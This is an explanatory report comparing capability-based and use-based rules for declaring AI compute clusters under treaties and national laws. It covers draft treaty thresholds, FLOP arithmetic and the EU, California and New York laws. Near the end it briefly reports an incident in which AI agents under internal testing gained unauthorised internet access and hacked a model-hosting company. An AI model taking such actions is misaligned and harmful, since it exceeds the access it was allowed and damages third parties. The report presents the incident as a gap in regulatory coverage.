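# Capability-based and use-based declaration rules for AI compute clusters

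## What a declaration of AI compute contains

A declaration of AI compute is a formal statement to a regulator, a treaty body or another state of what AI computing equipment someone has or what they do with it. Proposals for an international limit on AI development generally start with such declarations, because training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips, and nobody can check how a country uses its chips without knowing where they are. Outsiders can locate only some of the chips without declarations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which estimates that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI has identified the facilities that house 15 per cent of them, although it searched only for large facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing chips to come under a treaty's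 control because states declare them when they join.

Suppose such a treaty is in force and a state has declared 12,000 H100-equivalents, a unit of capacity based on a widely used Nvidia chip. Inspectors visit and find 20,000. The state replies that it never had to declare the other 8,000 because they were used for weather modelling, which the treaty does not cover.

Whether the state has broken the treaty depends on how the drafters wrote the declaration rule. If the rule covers installed capacity, meaning the most computation the equipment could perform per second, the declaration was 8,000 short and the weather doesn't matter. If the rule covers only equipment used for a regulated activity, such as training large models, the declaration may have been complete, and the dispute is about what the chips were running. An accurate count by the inspectors is therefore enough to settle the matter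 under a capacity rule but not under a use rule.

### Chips, clusters and units

An AI chip is a processor built mainly for neural network arithmetic, which is largely multiplying big tables of numbers. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

An AI compute cluster is a set of such chips networked closely enough to work on one task. Drafters decide how close that must be, and they can define it broadly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The treaty counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their host machines together carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or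 if they share workloads over a network. Under this definition, the 20,000 chips in the dispute would form a single cluster if they shared a building, even if no cable joined the weather machines to the rest.

Clusters do two main kinds of AI work, training and inference. Training creates or improves a model by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Inference is the running of a finished model. It takes roughly two operations per parameter for each word fragment of output, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion operations per fragment. That is tiny compared with training, but the total becomes significant when millions of people use the model at once. The same chips can do both jobs as well as non-AI work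 such as weather simulation, which is why people disagree about whether declaration rules should depend on a cluster's capability or its use.

Two abbreviations that look almost alike measure different things. FLOP counts arithmetic operations performed in total, and FLOP/s counts operations per second, so they stand to each other roughly as distance to speed. The 3 × 10²⁴ operations behind DeepSeek-V3 are FLOP. The 20,000 H100-equivalents in the inspectors' report come to about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Time connects them:

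total FLOP = peak FLOP/s × share of the peak achieved × seconds

Scher and colleagues treat half of peak speed as realistic but optimistic for a training job. At that rate, and with 16-bit arithmetic, the 8,000 disputed chips would need about nine days to perform as many operations as DeepSeek-V3's training used. A weather centre could run a training job of that size and still forecast the weather for the other 356 days of the year.

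The choice of unit often indicates what kind of rule the drafters had in mind. A threshold in FLOP/s suits a rule about capability, because a cluster has that capacity once it is installed, even if nobody switches it on. FLOP counts operations already performed, so a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, for example, suits a rule about use. Koopmanschap and Barten list both units as ways to set a treaty's limit, along with a third measure, total processing performance.

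Total processing performance (TPP), a measure from US export controls, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Speed alone is ambiguous because chips run faster on shorter numbers. An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so its owner could quote either speed. Its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824, at 16 bits and almost the same at 8 bits.

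An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, whatever hardware supplies it. Nvidia's older A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so one H100-equivalent takes a little over three A100s, and the 8,000 H100-equivalents in dispute could be 8,000 H100s or about 25,000 A100s. An inspector who counts chips and a ministry that reports H100-equivalents can therefore give very different figures and both be right. They have to convert their figures to the same unit before either accuses the other of misreporting.

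Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10,000 H100-equivalents with roughly 10 megawatts of power, which is also about the size above which satellites reliably detect a data centre. The declared 12,000 would be hard to hide, but satellites might miss the undeclared 8,000 in a building of their own.

### Trigger, content and consequence

To decide what a state must declare, drafters have to make three choices, which discussions of the subject often conflate. They choose the trigger (the fact that makes a declaration due), the content (what the declaration has to list), and the consequences (what the declarer must do or accept afterwards). Each can depend on what the equipment is capable of or on what it is doing, and the choice made for one does not determine the others.

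The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues illustrates a capability-based declaration. Each state would file a register of its clusters above a small size (16 H100-equivalents) and update it at least every 90 days. The register would give the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them, but not what the chips are running. Broken and surplus chips would count as working until the treaty's technical body certified their destruction. A state could not omit chips because they were switched off or used for weather forecasting.

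A separate article of the same draft would require a state to report any training run above 10²² FLOP before it begins, along with the code, the data and an estimate of the total computation. Use triggers this report, and most of its content describes use. A state with 20,000 idle chips would therefore file the register but no training report.

Under the draft, the consequences of registration depend on both a cluster's capacity and its likely use. Every registered cluster must accept continuous on-site verification because of its capacity, but the technical body would adapt its methods to each cluster, partly according to how likely it is to do AI work. A weather centre would still have to be registered, but it could then expect a different inspection regime from a laboratory that used to train frontier models.

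A rule can also work the other way round. A treaty could require declarations only from states that train large models, but make each declaration list every AI chip at the training site. The state in the dispute trains models on its 12,000 declared chips, so it would also have to declare the 8,000 weather chips in the same hall. Its defence that the weather chips did no regulated work would fail, because under this rule use determines whether a state must declare, not which chips it must list. Much confusion about "use-based" rules comes from assuming that a use-based trigger also limits what must be declared, which is true only if the drafters specify it.

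The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists whose views are not necessarily those of the UN, describes a more purely use-based design. Developers would notify their host government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and companies that rent out computing power would check the notification before granting large-scale access. Owning chips would not by itself require a notification. However, the brief's list of what a verifier could check covers both the hardware and its use: the number of chips in use, their energy consumption and location, the training data, and whether a system was at work in a particular industry, such as healthcare, finance or the military. A declaration could include any of these facts without including all of them.

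### Three families of rule

Most of the debate concerns the trigger and the consequences, and the rules on offer fall into three families.

A capability-based rule requires declaration of installed capacity above a threshold, whatever the equipment is running. Under this rule, the state had to declare the 8,000 chips even if it used them for weather modelling.

A use-based rule requires declaration only when someone uses compute, or intends to use it, for a named activity such as a large training run. A state that used 8,000 chips only to model the weather would not have to declare them.

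Under a mixed rule, installed capacity determines whether a cluster must be declared, and any further duties depend on how it is used. The state must declare the 8,000 chips but can then ask for lighter duties on the ground that it uses them to model the weather.

The use-based answer depends heavily on its proviso, and partly on how terms are defined. A forecasting office may use its chips to solve the equations of air flow, or it may train a neural network on past weather records. The draft treaty's definition of a training run covers any computation that optimises an AI's parameters, so under a use-based rule with that definition, training a large enough forecasting network would be regulated. The state could truthfully say that the chips were used for weather forecasting and still not be excused. The drafters must also settle who has to prove such a statement and what inspectors may presume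 in the meantime.

The draft treaty belongs to the mixed family. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) sketches another mixed procedure, for monitoring compute. The first stage excludes hardware that could not carry out a large training run, which removes most ordinary processors and most graphics chips not meant for data centres. In the second stage, a verifier checks how the remaining hardware is used, for instance by re-running part of a declared workload to see whether it happened as stated. The 8,000 chips are plainly capable of large-scale training, so they would go on to the second stage, and the weather claim would matter only there. Scher and Thiergart point out that the first stage could miss small clusters that look harmless separately but may become useful in combination, as methods improve for spreading one training run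 over many sites.

The families also give inspectors different starting points. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, say a verifier must confirm that the declared uses of compute were compliant and establish that there were no undeclared uses. The second task means accounting for the chips in known data centres and ruling out hidden ones. A capability-based or mixed declaration supplies a list of data centres to account for. A use-based declaration supplies a list of training runs, so the verifier has to learn about the remaining chips some other way before it can check how they were used. In the dispute, the inspectors found the 8,000 chips by visiting. If the state had housed them in another city, a use-based declaration would have given the inspectors no reason to go there.

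### Law and proposals in December 2026

No international agreement in force in December 2026 requires states to declare their AI clusters. The draft treaty and the UN board's notification scheme are proposals that no group of states has adopted.

The closest thing to a general AI treaty is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind and counted 21 signatories in June. But in late October the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed only one ratification, by the European Union. According to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, and then a wait of at least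 three months. It therefore cannot take effect before 2027. The convention covers the effect of AI systems on people's rights and does not deal with where chips are located.

Any limit on AI development would need the United States and China, but they have agreed on much less. At a summit in September 2026 they set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident and that the announced terms include no declarations of compute. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In November the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US treasury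 secretary, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This rule covers use but requires no declaration, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how it will work.

Two wider groupings also date from 2026, but neither has a purpose that amounts to a duty to declare clusters. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China says is meant to promote cooperation and global governance (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). The United States and partners including Japan, India and Britain signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of AI technology (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for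 safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026).

Domestic law has come closer. The EU's AI Act sets a use-based threshold, measured in training operations, and the US executive order of 2023, since revoked, had both a training trigger and a cluster trigger. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives the cluster trigger as 10²⁰ operations per second combined with fast networking. That is about 100,000 H100-equivalents, five times what the inspectors found, so under a treaty with the same threshold the state would not have had to declare either the 8,000 chips or the 12,000.

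## The case for declaring all installed capacity

The case for declaring all installed capacity is that inspectors can check which chips a site has more easily than what the chips are used for. An inspector can count the chips, read their serial numbers and look up their speed. To learn their purpose, the inspector has to rely on the operator's word and perhaps on logs that the operator also keeps. Supporters argue that a treaty between rivals should not depend on a fact that one rival controls and the other cannot easily check, even if states do not usually lie about purpose.

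In the dispute over the 8,000 weather chips, the state could still argue under a capacity rule that the inspectors miscounted or that some of the machines do not contain AI chips. A second visit could settle most such arguments. Under a use rule, an honest state and a cheating one would both say the chips were forecasting the weather, and a second count would not show which state was telling the truth.

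A count of chips also lets a verifier work out the largest training run the owner could have done, because a given number of chips can perform only so many operations in a month. A list of declared uses does not set such a limit, because an owner who was cheating would leave the important uses off the list.

### Chips that change jobs overnight

A declaration of purpose would be worth more if purposes lasted. Some operators change what their chips are doing every day.

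According to *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), a repost of an account by DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the V3 model, the company used all its nodes for inference during the day in early 2025, when demand was high. At night, when demand was low, it moved some of them to research and training. Each node is a server with eight H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Over the 24 hours to noon on 28 February, inference occupied 278 nodes (2,224 chips) at the peak and 226.75 nodes (1,814 chips) on average.

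The published figures are consistent. At the rental price DeepSeek assumed, $2 per chip-hour, 1,814 chips cost $87,072 a day, the same total that the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (2025) reported on 1 March. DeepSeek did not give the overnight minimum or the number of chips that were training at any hour, but the gap between the peak and the average is 410 chips, or 9,840 chip-hours a day. If DeepSeek had used all that time for training, at 40 per cent of the chips' peak speed and in 16-bit arithmetic, it would have performed about 1.4 × 10²² operations a day. At that rate it could have passed the draft treaty's reporting level of 10²² operations within a day, and 10²⁴, above which the draft would ban training, in about ten weeks. A declaration that the chips served chatbot users would still have been accurate every afternoon.

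DeepSeek used the same number formats for inference as for training, so an inspector could not have told from the format alone which job was running.

The engineering needed to switch chips between inference and training is fairly common. *ModelLess* (2026), a paper on sharing chips among models, describes an earlier scheduler called Lyra, which lends idle chips from an inference cluster to training jobs and takes them back when the cluster needs them. Training suits this arrangement because a job saves its progress regularly and can stop for minutes at a time, whereas a service with users waiting has to resume within seconds. A violator could therefore pause a training job when inspectors arrived and resume it after they left.

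Some chips do training and inference almost at once, so neither label describes them properly. *SpecInF* (2025) presents a system that fills the short idle phases of a training job with inference on the same chips. Large clusters also mix the two. *Harvest* (2026) cites records from 6,500 Alibaba chips that ran both, and observes that the mix of jobs on shared clusters shifts with the time of day and the season.

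These operators, who had no treaty to evade, share and switch chips because idle ones are expensive. A violator could therefore do the same without looking unusual. A count of chips changes only when someone installs, moves or destroys them, so a register that states update every 90 days can keep up with the changes, whereas a statement of how the chips are used could become wrong on the day it is made.

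### The draft agreement and its 16-chip threshold

The most complete proposal for a capacity rule is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. It covers every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the same threshold and compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

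This is much lower than the thresholds in other proposals. Keep the Future Human, an essay by Anthony Aguirre, would require stricter verification for fast-linked clusters capable of 10¹⁸ operations per second, or about 1,000 H100s. The revoked US order set its threshold a hundred times higher, at 10²⁰.

A cluster can cross MIRI's threshold by speed or by memory. The memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount on 16 H100s, is meant to make it harder to spread an illicit training run over many small sets of chips. It matters for chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed. Nvidia's H200 performs arithmetic as fast as an H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so ten H200s would exceed the memory limit while counting as only ten H100s in speed. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the If Anyone Builds It website, had no memory test. It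 noted that 16 chips was already twice the limit that the accompanying book had called clearly safe.

Chips form one cluster by sharing a site, fast links or workloads. Scher and colleagues set the limit for links at 25 gigabits per second because that is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so a household would not reach it by accident. Their examples of covered clusters include:

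- Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a single rack-sized system
- three servers with eight H100s each in the same building
- Huawei's CloudMatrix 384
- a pod of 32 of Google's TPUv6e chips
- every supercomputer

Two of the eight-chip servers would hold exactly 16 H100s and fall just outside the rule. The last example would cover most national weather centres. Scher and colleagues say there is no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, so the agreement covers any cluster above the threshold that could be configured to train or run AI.

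The duties fall on states, which would have to impose them on owners. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, every covered cluster must be in a declared facility that inspectors can reach, for instance within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights. The owner of a large data centre could keep the building and the chips but would accept monitoring. A laboratory with 24 H100s might have to move them to a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

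Owners could not split a cluster to get below the threshold or rotate chips among sites to avoid monitoring. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval from the agreement's technical body. If that body decided its checks on use could not rule out prohibited work, the chips would have to stay powered off.

The number 16 comes mainly from arithmetic. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 16 H100s perform

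16 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second,

or about 2 × 10²³ in a year. They would therefore need about 5 years to reach 10²⁴ operations and about 500 years to reach 10²⁶. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed, and 50 per cent of peak.

| Assumption for 16 H100s | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 40% of peak | 18 days | 5 years | 500 years |
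| 8-bit, 50% of peak (Scher and colleagues) | 7 days | 2 years | 200 years |
| 8-bit, full peak speed | 4 days | 1 year | 100 years |

The last row gives the upper limit. Even an owner who somehow ran all 16 chips perfectly would take a year to reach the banned level, whatever the owner said the chips were for. An owner could pass the reporting level of 10²² operations in days, outside any declared facility. Scher and colleagues accept this because models of that size have so far appeared harmless.

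The case for declaring all installed capacity is somewhat weaker for small clusters, because inspectors can count chips only after finding them. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* concedes that a 16-chip limit "probably isn't reliably monitorable", but adds that a two-year training run might be discovered because it would be longer than any before it.

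### The objection that 16 is too low

After MIRI released the draft, a reader objected online that the limit was too strict. The largest training runs then took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and the reader calculated that 16 H100s would need 1,981 years to perform that many. Since runs of that size had not caused a catastrophe, the reader thought it would be enough to keep unmonitored clusters about 50 years from the frontier. A tenfold improvement in algorithms would cut the 1,981 years to about 198, and four times as many chips would cut that to about 50, so the reader proposed a limit of around 64 H100s.

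MIRI's team replied that most of the disagreement came from the choice of target. The reader was measuring the time to 5 × 10²⁶ operations, while the draft bans training above 10²⁴, a limit 500 times lower. The team also recommended assuming 8-bit arithmetic. On MIRI's assumptions, 64 H100s would reach that limit in six months.

MIRI does not think today's frontier models are dangerous in the relevant sense, but says nobody knows how much training a dangerous system would take. It also cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year, and expects newer data to show a faster decline. At the estimated rate, the tenfold improvement in the reader's calculation would take about two years, and the 500-fold gap between the two targets would close in under six years.

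The reader's 50-year margin therefore holds only if something slows algorithmic progress. The draft agreement would restrict research for this purpose. A limit of 64 chips might be safe enough if the restrictions worked well, but even 16 would soon be too many if they failed. Scher and colleagues say the limit might then have to come down to 8.

Someone can accept a rule that all installed capacity above a threshold must be declared without accepting a particular threshold. A treaty that banned only runs above 10²⁶ operations could set the threshold at 1,600 H100-equivalents. Even the largest undeclared cluster, running at 40 per cent of peak, would then need about five years to exceed the limit.

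### What a capacity rule still has to define

Under a capacity rule, parties argue about definitions rather than a cluster's purpose. Inspectors can settle most of these arguments by looking at the hardware, if the definitions are precise. Arms control treaties often use agreed counting rules for the same reason.

The drafters have to say which numerical precision applies when counting installed capacity. For training runs, the draft counts either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so an operator cannot halve the total by switching to 8-bit arithmetic. For installed capacity, it defines an H100-equivalent by both 16-bit speed and TPP, which agree for an H100 but may differ for other chips. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 8,000 trillion 4-bit ones, would have a TPP of 16,000 by the first figure and 32,000 by the second.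 Ten of these chips would count as about 10 H100-equivalents or about 20, and only the higher count would bring them under the rule.

Capability-based rules also need to define which chips count. The draft's definition of an AI chip includes graphics processors and any other hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI, but it leaves the details to an unwritten annex. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. If a hundred gaming computers in one building each had a fifth of an H100's capacity, they would total 20 H100-equivalents, and a literal reading of the rule could cover them. Scher and colleagues clearly don't intend this, because they chose the threshold partly to avoid affecting hobbyists and consumers.

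*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the earlier study by Scher and Thiergart, borrows the test in US export controls, which is based on a chip's total performance, its performance density and whether the maker markets it for data centres. The US government had to revise that test because AI chips proved hard to define. The marketing criterion also reintroduces purpose, since it depends on what the maker says the chip is for.

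A chip that could run models but not practically train them would be a natural candidate for exclusion. Scher and Thiergart estimate that developing and testing one would take at least two years. They warn that a capable state might still find ways to train models on it, for example by sending the missing operations to other chips.

The hardest thing to define is what counts as a separate site. "In the same place" could mean a room, a building or a whole campus, and the draft gives only the example of three servers in one building. The 25-gigabit test applies to the total across all links between machines, so a large enough group on ordinary connections could exceed it.

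The shared-workload test makes the rule depend partly on use, which it is supposed to ignore. Suppose a company has 16 H100s in each of ten cities, with slow links between them. If each site serves local customers, the company has ten clusters at the threshold and none above it. If the sites train a model together, they form one cluster of 160 chips, which the company must declare. The hardware is the same in both cases, so inspectors would have to find out what it was running. The ban on splitting clusters raises a similar difficulty, because it depends on whether the owner split them to escape the rule.

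Drafters could avoid both problems by adding up each owner's chips across all sites in a country. Many small sites would then have to file declarations, and owners might respond by dividing their chips among shell companies.

### Tracking chips or tracking buildings

Scher and Thiergart think it is better for a treaty to track chips from the factory onwards than to try to simplify the count by registering data centres. Their main reason is that a state could hide the data centres that matter.

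A state could divide a training run that needs 100,000 H100s among 20 sites with 5,000 chips each. Even if this made the run 30 per cent more expensive, a government that wanted to break a treaty could afford it. Google has already trained Gemini models across several data centres, though over its own fast network. Each 5,000-chip site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 existing data centres have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, so a state might not need to build anything. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation chips perform per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. If that continues, a site could match 5,000 H100s with only about 1.5 megawatts after three years.

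A register of buildings would also include much that has nothing to do with AI. If states had to declare every data centre above 5 megawatts, the list would contain hundreds or thousands of sites, some of them running classified government networks. In 2024 more than 80 per cent of data-centre electricity went to work other than AI, though that share has probably fallen since. Inspectors at any of these sites would still end up asking whether there were AI chips inside. Under a treaty that tracked chips, they could start with that question, and governments would have less reason to fear exposing their other secrets.

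Chip supply is also much easier to monitor than building construction, because fewer than 20 factories make the advanced chips that AI needs. Scher and Thiergart would still monitor data-centre construction too, and they think that tracking buildings may be enough for domestic regulation, where owners are less likely to attempt an elaborate deception. The MIRI draft combines the two methods by tracking chips from production until they are installed in a declared facility.

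Under a capacity rule, a verifier can check a state's declaration against independent factory records. If those records show that the state received 50,000 chips and its register lists 40,000, the state has to explain what happened to the other 10,000. A use rule lacks this check because there are no comparable outside records of training runs.

The comparison works only for chips made after tracking starts. Scher and colleagues therefore argue that states must also find the existing stock, even if new production soon dwarfs it, because a secret project needs a certain number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the world's total. Monitoring factories from now on would not show where the roughly 20 million existing frontier chips had gone.

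## The case for declaring only regulated uses

A register of every large cluster would list weather centres, universities and film studios alongside the few companies that train the most capable AI models. Supporters of a use-based rule think this puts the duty to declare on the wrong people. They argue that the danger comes from particular activities, above all training very capable models, and not from owning chips. Most owners of large clusters never attempt such training, so supporters want the law to require declarations only from the developers who do.

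One argument for declaring only regulated uses is that they would probably occupy a small share of the world's frontier chips. At 40 per cent of peak speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the level at which California's AI law applies, would occupy about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. Forty such runs at once would need about 1.2 million H100s, or roughly 6 per cent of the world's 20 million frontier chips. AI developers use many more chips than that for experiments and for serving customers, but few of those jobs would be regulated training runs.

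Developers also know their models' data, design and test results, whereas a company that rents out chips may have little idea what its customers are building. A regulator could not learn from a list of chip serial numbers whether a model can find software vulnerabilities. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, describes an approach that relies on what developers know. Companies with the technical expertise design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims.

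### Secrecy and privacy

A hardware register updated every 90 days would show how fast a company was expanding, which chips it had bought and where it kept them. Under a use-based rule, a bank or a cloud company that trained no large models would disclose none of this.

Companies that train large models might prefer the register, because the draft treaty's training report would include their code and data, which are worth far more to a rival than a count of chips. Most companies treat even the total computation used to train a model as a trade secret. Ritchie (2026) points out in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that developers know this figure but rarely publish it.

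Legislators can protect commercial secrets by limiting who receives them. California's lawmakers dropped a plan to publish risk assessments of models that developers use only internally. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explains that developers instead give summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. Confidential reporting would also work for a domestic hardware register, so commercial secrecy is a fairly weak reason to choose one rule over the other.

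A capability rule could expose military secrets, because under a treaty the recipient of the declarations may be an adversary. That adversary could use a list of clusters and their locations to choose targets. The size of a cluster at a weapons laboratory or an intelligence agency might also reveal how much code-breaking or weapons simulation it could do. Under a use rule, a state could keep such sites off the list as long as they did no regulated training. Governments will probably care about this argument more than any other, but a secret military site is also where a state would be most likely to hide a forbidden training run.

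One argument for a use rule is that it protects the privacy of the people whose data the chips process. A cloud company may handle a hospital's records and a newspaper's archive on the same machines, and under a use rule neither customer has to disclose its work. That advantage shrinks when inspectors check clusters with no declared uses. To confirm that such a cluster trained no large model, an inspector has to learn something about what it ran, including customers' jobs, whereas checking a capacity declaration can require only the chips' serial numbers. A use rule therefore requires fewer declarations but may need more intrusive inspections.

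### The EU's notification duty

The EU's AI Act contains the closest thing in force to a use-based declaration. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the European Commission after the model passes that level, or after the developer learns that it will. The developer can contest the presumption but must still notify the Commission. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These articles don't require anyone to declare chips.

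The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain how to work out the total. They tell developers to estimate it before the main training run starts, so the two weeks can begin before the model exists. A developer can work from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of peak achieved and the time. It can also work from the model's design:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × fragments of training data

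DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each word fragment, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion fragments. Training therefore took about 6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the EU threshold. A developer could train a model near the 2025 state of the art without reaching the threshold that triggers a notice.

The guidelines accept estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30 per cent. A developer that reports 9 × 10²⁴ may therefore have used up to 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold.

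The Act's preamble says that the computation total covers activities meant to improve a model before its release. Its examples are pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data, usually by predicting the next fragment; the generation of synthetic data, which is training material written by another AI model; and fine-tuning, in which developers adapt a trained model. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

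### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, sets a threshold ten times higher. It defines a frontier model as a broadly trained model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025) notes that the revoked 2023 US executive order used the same figure. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that SB 53 counts operations from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. In reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks and developers adjust it to make successful attempts more likely.

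The duties fall on anyone who has "trained or initiated the training" of such a model (quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*). The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had earlier proposed a $100 million threshold to spare smaller startups.

Training a frontier model triggers a developer's duties under SB 53, but the law does not require the developer to tell the state that a run is about to begin. Developers must publish safety information when they release a frontier model and report serious incidents. The largest must also publish their procedures for managing risk. A regulator could not learn from any of this how many runs were in progress or where.

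New York's RAISE Act also has a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes an earlier version, bill A 6953, which also had a training-cost threshold of about $100 million and covered some smaller models that cost at least $5 million. When the governor signed the act in December 2025, she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. It is due to take effect in January 2027. Illinois has since passed a similar law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

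| Rule | Training threshold (FLOP) | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the Commission, then manage the model's risks |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish safety information and report incidents |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Much the same as California |
| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | 10²² | Report the run before it begins |

At 40 per cent of peak speed, the 8,000 weather chips in the inspectors' dispute could pass the EU threshold in about 37 days and California's in about a year. Neither law would require the chips' owner to declare anything until it trained a model or planned to.

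### Clusters and runs that nobody declares

Under use-based rules, a regulator gets no declaration when the owner of a cluster that could train a large model says the cluster is used for other work, or when a developer doesn't report a large training run. From declarations alone, the regulator can't distinguish either case from one in which nothing happened.

Outsiders cannot reliably estimate the training computation that developers don't report. Ritchie reports that half of the models in one widely used dataset have no estimate of training computation, and that the missing ones are mostly frontier models. Existing estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30. If the estimate is 10²⁵ operations, the true figure could be anywhere from 3 × 10²³, far below the EU threshold, to 3 × 10²⁶, well above California's. A regulator could hardly use such an estimate to accuse a developer of failing to report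 a run.

Domestic regulators can also learn of violations from whistleblowers. A large training run involves many employees, and California's SB 53 protects those who report violations and lets them recover legal fees if they win in court. But lawmakers removed contractors from the protections and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million, so a single fine would add less than 1 per cent to the cost. A company would have more to fear from the scandal. These safeguards mostly disappear between countries, because an engineer on a secret government project cannot expect that government to protect them if they leak.

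Drafters of a use rule also have to foresee which activities will matter. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally gained unauthorised internet access and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article in Mission Local, reports that the state said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, the law in the title. OpenAI had opposed the law, but in August it asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

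The agents did the damage while they were running, so a rule limited to training would not have regulated the test. State senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident because it had several triggers. The bill would also have required operators of very large clusters to check any customer who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, which would have given someone other than the developer a reason to notice an undeclared run.

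### Whether training compute still marks the dangerous models

A use rule with a fixed training threshold works only if the models that matter exceed it, and some may not. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that the company had used less than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes his further remark that in many cases they "used considerably less". The post also reports an online clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training.

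Under California's definition, a model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations is not a frontier model, however capable it is. Anthropic would still have duties as a company if it had trained any model above the threshold. One reply to the post points out that Kaplan wrote "most", so the company's larger Mythos and Fable models may have used more. But the duty to publish a report at release applies only to frontier models, so Anthropic could release a model that advanced the state of the art without having to publish one. A competitor that trained only models below the threshold would fall outside the law entirely.

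In 2025, Orrick's lawyers worried that more models would cross the threshold as computing power grew, and that the law would spread to smaller developers. That may still happen, but capable models can also stay below a fixed threshold because developers need less computation to train them. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, but still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

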